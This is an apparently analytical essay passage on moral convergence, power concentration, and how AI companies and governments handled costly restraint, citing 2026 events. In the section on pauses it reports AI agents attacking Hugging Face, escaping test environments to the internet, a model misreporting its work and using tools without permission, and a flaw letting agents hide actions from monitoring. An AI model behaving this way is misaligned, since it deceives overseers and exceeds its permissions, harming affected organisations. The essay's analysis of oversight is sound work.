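If there are objective moral truths, people who reason well have something to converge on, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that makes convergence more likely. But those truths may not resemble what anyone now wants, and might strike most people as alien. Philosophers also disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily makes a person less willing to do it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what is right, as some of us avoid lectures about how much we ought to give to charity. Otherwise, they may find out and carry on as before, like people who agree that they should give more but don't do so.

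If there are no objective moral truths, the "correct" view for each person is whatever she would prefer after ideal reflection. That view is closer to her existing motives, so she is more likely to act on it. But then nothing leads different people to the same answer. Two people might both conclude that only pleasure matters, and they would still have to agree on which possible experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them with the fewest resources. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to move from their present views. Some readers replied that, after reflection, they would still want other people to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

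If there are no moral truths, the case against convergence relies heavily on the target being narrow. If I need the future to contain exactly the experiences I would choose, your slightly different choice ruins it for me. But if I would be content with any world full of happy people, we only need to agree roughly, and ordinary human sympathy might be enough for that. If there are moral truths, the obstacle is people's weak motivation to act on them. That obstacle remains even if the target is wide, though a wide target would make it less important for people to learn the whole truth.

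### Moral trade

Bargaining requires much less agreement. In a moral trade, people with different moral views make an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) compares this to two children who swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's. An online reference entry, also called *Moral trade*, gives the example of Paul, who cares more about the poor, agreeing to become a vegetarian if Greg, who cares more about animals, gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, applies the idea to political opponents such as Democrats and Republicans. Their deep disagreement gives them something to trade, though it is usually seen as an obstacle to dealing with each other.

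Bargaining over space could bring enormous gains. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. The majority would get almost everything it wanted, and the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. A similar bargain could protect digital minds. If most people didn't care about them, but treating them well cost little, a minority that cared could pay for it. Groups that value different things could even share the same resources, for instance by creating people who are both very happy and very wise.

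Advanced AI might remove some of the obstacles that make such trades rare now. AI delegates could search for good bargains and draw up contracts that neither side could break. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such trades the most likely route to a mostly great future if the target is narrow. This route requires only that a meaningful minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million (about 8,000 people today), reach the correct view and care about it.

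### How bargains fail

Dividing the galaxies works because the majority is satisfied with one. If two groups both want as many resources as possible for different purposes, any galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. People with similar moral views can be the worst trading partners. For example, two people who both think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

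Wealth may make this problem more common, because people who have satisfied their limited wants will turn to their unlimited ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in ten of the people whose wants grow in proportion to their resources. If the members of this group had equal resources and could not gain by trading with each other, the altruists would hold at most a tenth of the group's resources, and they might disagree about how to use that share.

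Threats could do more damage than a lack of trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. He can give in and have less to spend on what he values, or refuse and risk her carrying out the threat. Either way, he is worse off than if they had never met. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they have more to protect and are less willing to make threats of their own.

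Suppose people use a share *s* of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used that way does *w* times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The value of the future, as a share of the best possible, is then

(1 − *s*) − *ws*

If threats use up 1% of all resources and harm and good weigh equally, the future keeps 98% of its value. If harm weighs a hundred times as much, the future's value is slightly negative. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should weigh about four to ten times as much as good ones. With a weight of ten, the future would keep 89% of its value, and threats would have to use up about 9% of all resources to cancel the good entirely. So on his weights a few threats would be bad but bearable, provided that causing suffering takes at least as many resources as creating happiness. On views that give suffering overwhelming weight,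 a future with many bargainers could easily be worse than extinction.

Laws against blackmail might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with very different values could agree on such laws or keep them in force. They also say they haven't studied threats closely. Few people publish on the subject, partly because learning about it can make threats more likely.

Voting can also prevent good trades. Most rich countries make it a crime to distribute psychedelic drugs, which the majority doesn't care for and a minority values highly. A future majority could similarly ban whatever is most valuable according to the correct moral view, without malice, because most people saw no point in it. This risk makes the problem of threats harder to solve, since an authority strong enough to stop people from threatening each other could also enforce a harmful ban.

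### How many people hold power

Trade also requires at least one party who holds the correct view. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people have power, such a person is less likely to be among them. They don't quantify this, but if a fraction *f* of people would reach the correct view and be moved by it, a random group of *n* people contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

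| Share of people who would reach the correct view | 1 person | 10 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The first row makes a strong case for sharing power among a thousand people instead of ten. The last row shows how much that case depends on the fraction of people who hold the correct view, which nobody knows. If the fraction is one in a million, a group would need about 700,000 people to have an even chance of including anyone with that view.

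This calculation, like the one for a committee of five, assumes that members are drawn randomly and independently, which would not be true of one company's senior staff.

Above all, it assumes that a small minority can bargain. Dividing power among more people doesn't change the average share held by those with the correct view. A single ruler has a 1% chance of holding that view and controlling everything. Among a thousand people, about ten will hold it, with 1% of the power between them. If those ten can trade their 1% for most of what they want, as in the division of the galaxies, the larger group is far better. If everyone wants the same resources and has nothing to trade, an average of 1% goes to people with the correct view either way. If the other 990 can take what the ten own, the ten get nothing. The ten need secure property and contracts that somebody will enforce, or something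 the others want from them.

A larger group is also more likely than a single ruler to include someone with terrible values, and even one such member could make threats. Sharing power therefore protects the future much better if the members can stop each other from carrying out threats.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

A good future may not require anyone to aim for it. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, yet people pursuing their own gain have made it far richer. If everyone came to understand what was good for them and pursued it, the combined result might come close to the best possible future.

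Moorhouse and MacAskill think self-interest could lead powerful people to create a good future on one set of views, where a future's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and anyone who has a good experience can tell that it is good. Self-interested people would then tend to discover the same valuable experiences and fill the world with them. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, and a selfish person has no reason to create such minds, or to create additional happy people who do nothing for him. He also has some reason to create digital servants whose lives are poor. Self-interest could therefore make powerful people very well off while doing little for anyone else, just as markets do little for people with no money.

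Useful things might also be good in themselves. Nearly any ambitious project requires knowledge, so a civilisation that didn't value knowledge for its own sake would still acquire a lot of it, though less than one that did. This is a reason to expect a future with a good deal of value, but not one close to the best.

### Better ships and worse seas

One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questioned whether people should aim at a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's task to sailing to a small, distant island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve the ship. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the voyage will probably miss the island. Steady improvement would leave people somewhere much better than today, while a failed attempt at perfection might leave them with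 nothing.

This is a sensible worry about anyone who would gamble what we have for a small chance of perfection, for example by handing all power to one promising ruler. It has less force against MacAskill's proposal, which is to aim first for what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. That sounds much like improving the ship. The two approaches would conflict only if the way to a good nearby future closed off a much better one, as a comfortable but permanent settlement might.

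A more serious criticism is that the essays neglect futures that are worse than extinction. In the toy model with five factors, no future can score below zero, however much suffering it contains. Moorhouse told readers that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely or don't matter. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create terrible things, and suspects that work on making good futures better is usually the higher priority, though he says he is far from certain. But anyone deciding whom to trust with power has to consider the negative futures too, because a ruler who achieved only 10% of the best future's value might still be tolerable, while one who filled the galaxy with suffering would not be.

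### An estimate, and a temptation

MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. This estimate is his judgement rather than a calculation from data, and it has risen about tenfold since his 2022 book. As he and Moorhouse define value, it means that surviving is about as good as a 5% to 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. A reader with modest hopes would put the figure far higher, and one who expects widespread suffering might put it below zero. Moorhouse points out that even a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could contain far more joy than all of history so far.

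Someone who accepts the low figure and expects no convergence may conclude that the only way to get a good future is to take power personally. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this with a rough calculation. A person who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, on her own view, by about one part in a million. If convergence is common, she could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in 100,000, which they consider achievable. So they think she should act mainly as if convergence were common. MacAskill adds in a footnote that this reasoning doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful. A head of state or the chief executive of a leading AI company would not have the same reason for restraint.

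## How have AI companies and governments behaved when restraint was costly?

MacAskill's argument for restraint leaves out heads of state and the chief executives of leading AI companies, who might gain the most from taking power. We can learn something about them from how they have behaved, especially when behaving well meant giving something up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promises to benefit humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test "emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic, its rival OpenAI and several governments have faced a few such tests. In each case, it matters what they would have lost by keeping a promise and whether anyone could have enforced it.

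### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. It later added a business that took investors' money, under the control of the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of worries about AI safety. Still, the directors' legal right to dismiss a chief executive gave them little power once the staff and investors sided with him.

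Nonprofit control makes a company less attractive to investors, and OpenAI needed a lot of investment. It first proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants, with little say over the business. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of about a year and a half that ended in concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

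In the October 2025 agreement, officials with legal power over OpenAI got it to accept limits it had not offered. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. A special share would preserve this power even if the foundation sold its whole stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this arrangement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did.

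The foundation's directors decide whether to use its powers, and nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to overrule themselves to stop a release. By default, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. The agreement required OpenAI to add one more foundation-only director within a year. About six weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, who set out the strategy-stealing assumption. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, grades this as meeting the minimum requirements but not the intent.

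### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic and gave it a different safeguard. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the trust a "modest experiment" and explains that, as a check on the trustees, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questions how much the trust could do if the stockholders it was meant to restrain could override it.

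Anthropic gave more detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing says that the company's seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Press reports usually say that the trust chooses four directors and the other shareholders choose three. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can't appoint or remove its fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If so, the trust's majority depends partly on the founders.

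NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights would have to agree to abolish the trust, so a single founder could block this. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might still ally against the trustees and neutralise their power in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

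Those allies would have a strong financial motive to avoid delays. Each founder's stake is worth over $20 billion, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose at least $2 billion and the employees about $23 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so most of their loss would fall on charities. This weakens the selfish motive, but a founder who hopes to do good with the money may be just as reluctant to lose it.

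### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defined levels of capability and the safety measures each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping this promise.

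Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, the company would now consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust precautions. If rivals are advancing with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay". The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports and provides for outside reviewers.

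*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a serious argument, with the same structure as the case of the fish farmer who runs his filter while everyone else switches theirs off, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the company's own account in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, competition had since grown and effective regulation had not arrived, but people rely on a promise to pause because they expect such pressure.

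Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. That last conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic announced and explained the policy change, and so did not rely on the concealment that would fail Baier's moral test. But nobody outside the company could hold it to the old policy. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

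In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite government pressure. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to loosen those limits or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though the label may have cost it more. Pausing training while rivals continued could have cost far more than either.

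Restraint has since become more expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the leases equal about six years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can afford them only if it keeps growing quickly, although it has a large reserve from the $81.3 billion it raised by selling shares to the public on 19 November.

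Amodei said that day that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as more guarded. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does too. If a rival raced ahead, Anthropic might not be able to honour both statements.

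### Pauses in 2026

Both companies also gave things up in 2026, as the table shows.

| Step | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model (April) | Its own tests found that Mythos could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Mythos stayed restricted, but a similar model with more safeguards went on general release on 9 June |
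| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training (announced 31 August) | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model had got onto the internet through a configuration error | 11 days |
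| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model had failed internal safety tests | OpenAI cancelled the October release |

Three of these steps followed incidents in which AI systems had already got into places they were not supposed to be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's August measures to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber danger in the company's own framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety work. Stopping after an accident is better than carrying on, but we can't count on learning this way if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

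OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example of precaution because it came before the public could use the model. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model did better than its predecessors on complex tasks without human help but followed users' intentions less well. It also did not always report honestly what it had done, and it sometimes kept using outside tools without permission when this could have been dangerous. The timing was commercially awkward, since OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference. The company still plans to build later models on the same base.

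Self-interest could explain much of this. Few customers want an assistant that lies about its work, and a company whose agents break into other firms can expect lawsuits. The shopkeeper in Baier's example has the same kind of reason not to sell poisoned food. We can rely on this self-interest as long as customers can tell that something is wrong and can go elsewhere. It protects less against dangers that develop unnoticed or harm people who aren't customers.

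The Mythos decision also came at a convenient time. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed on the delay, but "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". Having the lead is one of the two situations in which Anthropic would still consider waiting under its revised policy.

Outsiders could check only part of what the companies did. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had set AI agents to attack its own defences. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said that the agents had escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and that it had then repaired the weaknesses.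 The day before that statement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported that an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Campaign money

Companies can also make restraint easier to avoid by influencing the law. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker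 Power in the Midterms*, HR NEWS, 2026). Amodei and other supporters of stricter rules fund a rival network called Public First.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June. Since his side had more money, Leading the Future can't have won simply by outspending it. But other legislators may have noticed that writing an AI law can draw this kind of opposition. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* said the network meant to intimidate them.

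Public opposition may have hindered the AI super PACs in the midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In November, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, but many of them had safe seats. It lost its largest gamble, a Senate race in South Carolina. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including the architects of state AI laws in Colorado and California. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

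Voters still have leverage over AI companies, even when the companies' owners spend heavily. That leverage is weaker when voters can't see who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog thinks this broke disclosure rules. Public First's donors have interests too. Stricter rules would bind Anthropic, one of those donors, but smaller competitors might find them harder to afford.

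### What governments have done

Governments also find restraint difficult, because they fear losing investment or falling behind a rival country. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to self-police. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety role for a committee of each board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also required little change from some signatories. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that OpenAI already had a safety committee and that Anthropic's board had one too. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

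Illinois has written audits of AI developers into law, so a company there that refuses one risks more than its reputation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act allows it to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, which is enough to matter to shareholders but small compared with its $417 billion of leases. The EU has also hesitated over the cost of its rules. In July, a few days before these powers began, it postponed other duties, for AI systems it classes as high-risk, to December 2027 and August 2028.

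American states have been more willing to act than the federal government. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. These are present harms, but officials who can demand documents can learn a good deal about how a company works. The federal government, by contrast, used its power to punish Anthropic for refusing some military and surveillance work. A government that behaves this way can't easily serve as the outside check that keeps a company restrained, because it may be the one asking the company to give up its restraint.

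The United States and China announced on 25 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, and neither country gives up much by setting it up. Slowing down together would be much harder, because each country would have to let the other inspect its AI development.

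### How governments could lose the choice

Governments may also wait too long to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks what would make restraint impossible even if governments came to want it. He imagines an international ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and inspect each other. People could keep using existing AI systems.

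Such a ban is much easier to enforce on training than on use. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models fit in about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to look for small clusters everywhere.

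Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips could do the same job in the same time after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster rate. A ban on large clusters would then no longer prevent that training.

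Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including progress in methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model. He considers six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips and society's growing dependence on AI, and four reversible, including company influence and governments' refusal to accept inspection. The midterm elections fit his view that company influence is reversible, since voters reduced it within a year. But if someone releases a dangerous model before a legislature recovers its independence, the legislature may have few options left.

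Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends starting now with steps that demand little, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. His plan also risks concentrating power. He acknowledges that governments might secretly stockpile chips before a ban, and officials who monitor every large data centre and interview researchers would have considerable power over a vital technology. His early steps seem easier to justify than the full regime because they leave the decision open.

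### Who gains from warnings about superintelligence

Some critics think AI companies benefit from warnings of danger. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, present themselves as the only people who can protect everyone from it. In his view, that role requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people, and leaders who say that nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us". He also argues that governments write rules for hypothetical systems while neglecting people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

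The companies reply that somebody will build the technology, and that a careful developer at the frontier is better than a careless one. Amodei calls Anthropic's approach a "middle way". He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. A successful careful company can also push rivals to compete on safety.

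O'Sullivan is right that a warning can benefit the person who gives it, but that doesn't make the warning false, and the break-ins of 2026 are hard to dismiss as hypothetical. Warnings also don't always help a company sell itself. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its filing for investors, though O'Sullivan's argument might lead us to expect Anthropic to play it up there.

He is more convincing on the careful-developer argument. Every company can use it, though at most one can be the most careful, and each new entrant may make the others hurry. Altman described the rivalry in late 2026 as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad. The argument also depends on the careful company staying careful under pressure. Anthropic's policy change in February is evidence against that assumption, although its refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted supports it.

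### From small sacrifices to large ones

These cases cover about three years, and the sacrifices in them were mostly small, so we can learn little from them about much larger ones. Suppose a company will show restraint until the cost reaches some unknown limit, which is equally likely to lie in each of five ranges: $100 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $10 billion, and so on up to $10 trillion. The chance that it would give up $1 trillion is then one in five. If we see it give up $1 billion, we can rule out the lowest range, but the chance rises only to one in four. Seeing it give up $10 billion would raise the chance only to one in three.

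Broken promises are more informative than kept ones. A company that abandons a restraint to avoid a small loss will probably do the same to avoid a large one, while keeping a promise that requires little sacrifice proves little. Anthropic's abandoned pledge is therefore stronger evidence about conduct when the stakes are high than OpenAI's 11-day pause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic might still pause under an agreement that bound its rivals, and nobody has yet offered it one.

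We have somewhat better evidence about enforcement. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control after state officials insisted on it, but when its directors dismissed Altman, he returned within a week. Voters limited what campaign money could achieve. In each case, people outside the company's leadership had something it needed, such as legal approval, labour, investment or votes. A company or government with loyal AI workers might need much less from anyone else, and nobody has yet seen how one would behave.

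## What do divided power and checks protect, and what do they cost?

A society that divides power needs several holders of power who are able and willing to stop each other, rather than one trustworthy ruler. Under pluralism, many groups keep enough power to pursue and defend their different values. The arguments for pluralism and for checks have different premises, so advanced AI could undermine one argument and leave another intact.

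### Rival ambitions

The most famous argument for dividing power is in *The Federalist 51*, which appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788 under the pseudonym Publius. Publius, probably James Madison, defended the proposed US Constitution on the assumption that officials would abuse power if they could. His remedy was to set officials against each other: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argued that each branch of government needs legal means to resist the others, and that its members need personal motives to use them.

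Checks between branches work only if each branch has a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches and should not depend on those branches for their salaries. Legislatures tend to dominate republics, so Madison wanted to split the legislature in two. He also expected the federal and state governments to restrain each other. But he thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, and he called the other safeguards "auxiliary precautions".

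Madison also wanted to protect minorities from majorities. One way is to create an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary monarch. He thought this protection was precarious, because the monarch might side with the oppressors or turn against everyone. He preferred a large society with so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble.

Advanced AI could undermine this design without anyone amending the constitution. If the president's staff, the legislature and the courts all relied on one company's AI to research and draft their decisions, that company could influence all three at once, even though they would still have separate elections and salaries. Replacing officials with AI would also remove the personal motives that Madison relied on. A human inspector might defy a president out of pride or concern for her reputation, but an AI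 inspector would do so only if its designers had given it that aim and the president couldn't change it.

### The kind master

Madison wanted to prevent abuses of power, but the philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), objects to unchecked power even when nobody abuses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind, so he must watch the master's moods. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without answering to her interests, and she is free only if nobody has that ability. On this view, people under Seth Herd's benevolent ruler would not be free, even if the ruler made them all rich.

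Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that this standard is too high for any society to meet. A large enough group of citizens could join against any one person, so everybody is always at somebody's mercy. The objection succeeds against a strict version of Pettit's view, but a defender could answer that domination comes in degrees, since organising a million people is much harder than giving an order. Loyal AI would widen that difference in difficulty, because one person could interfere with everyone without persuading anybody to help.

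Pettit's argument won't persuade someone who judges power only by its results. That person might still want checks, because a ruler's kindness may not last.

### Experiment and correction

John Stuart Mill gave a different reason for pluralism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that nobody is infallible, so a government that silences an opinion may be suppressing the truth. People also learn which ways of life are good by watching others try them. Karl Popper applied a similar idea to government in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He favoured small reforms that people could test and reverse.

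After cancelling school exams in 2020, the British government assigned grades by algorithm, and the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. A public outcry was enough to make the government return to teachers' assessments (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026, *The Digital Gorilla*). The harm was visible, the victims could protest, and ministers needed their parents' votes.

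Experiments teach people little if everyone tries the same thing. A hundred governments that followed one AI adviser's economic plan would be running one experiment. People also need to see how others live and be free to copy them, and after a failure, someone must still be able to learn from it. Under these conditions, pluralism also allows moral trade between groups that never come to agree.

### Many voters and one adviser

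The Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical reason for sharing decisions in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has one right answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101

which is about 98%. On average 60.6 people vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, and a majority needs only 51. Three such voters would do only slightly better than one, at 65%. If each of the 101 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, so the theorem favours large groups only when their members are better than a coin toss.

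Now suppose everyone consults the same AI adviser, which is right 60% of the time, and votes as it recommends. They will all be right or all be wrong, so the majority is right 60% of the time and the other hundred voters add no accuracy. Even occasional reliance on the adviser makes the majority much less accurate. In this table, each person follows the adviser with a fixed probability and otherwise judges independently, with a 60% chance of being right.

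| Chance that a voter follows the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

A more accurate adviser could reverse the conclusion. If it were right 99% of the time, voters would make fewer mistakes by following it than by thinking for themselves. But anyone who could secretly alter it could then decide the vote. Using several companies' systems would help only if they made different mistakes, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention research suggesting that different language models may converge on similar internal representations.

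The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer and that voters want to find it. It can help a parliament judge whether a dam is safe, but not how to divide the water between farmers and fishers who want different things.

### Democracy and growth

Economists have looked for the benefits of divided power in growth figures. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that democratisation raised income per person by about 20% after 25 years. Countries often become democratic after a slump, so a normal recovery can look like an effect of democracy. To account for this, they compared each country with itself over time and controlled for its income in the preceding years. The 20% gain works out to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is roughly half of what Jones and Olken attribute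 to a leader one standard deviation better than average, though a country has more control over whether it holds elections than over whether it gets such a leader.

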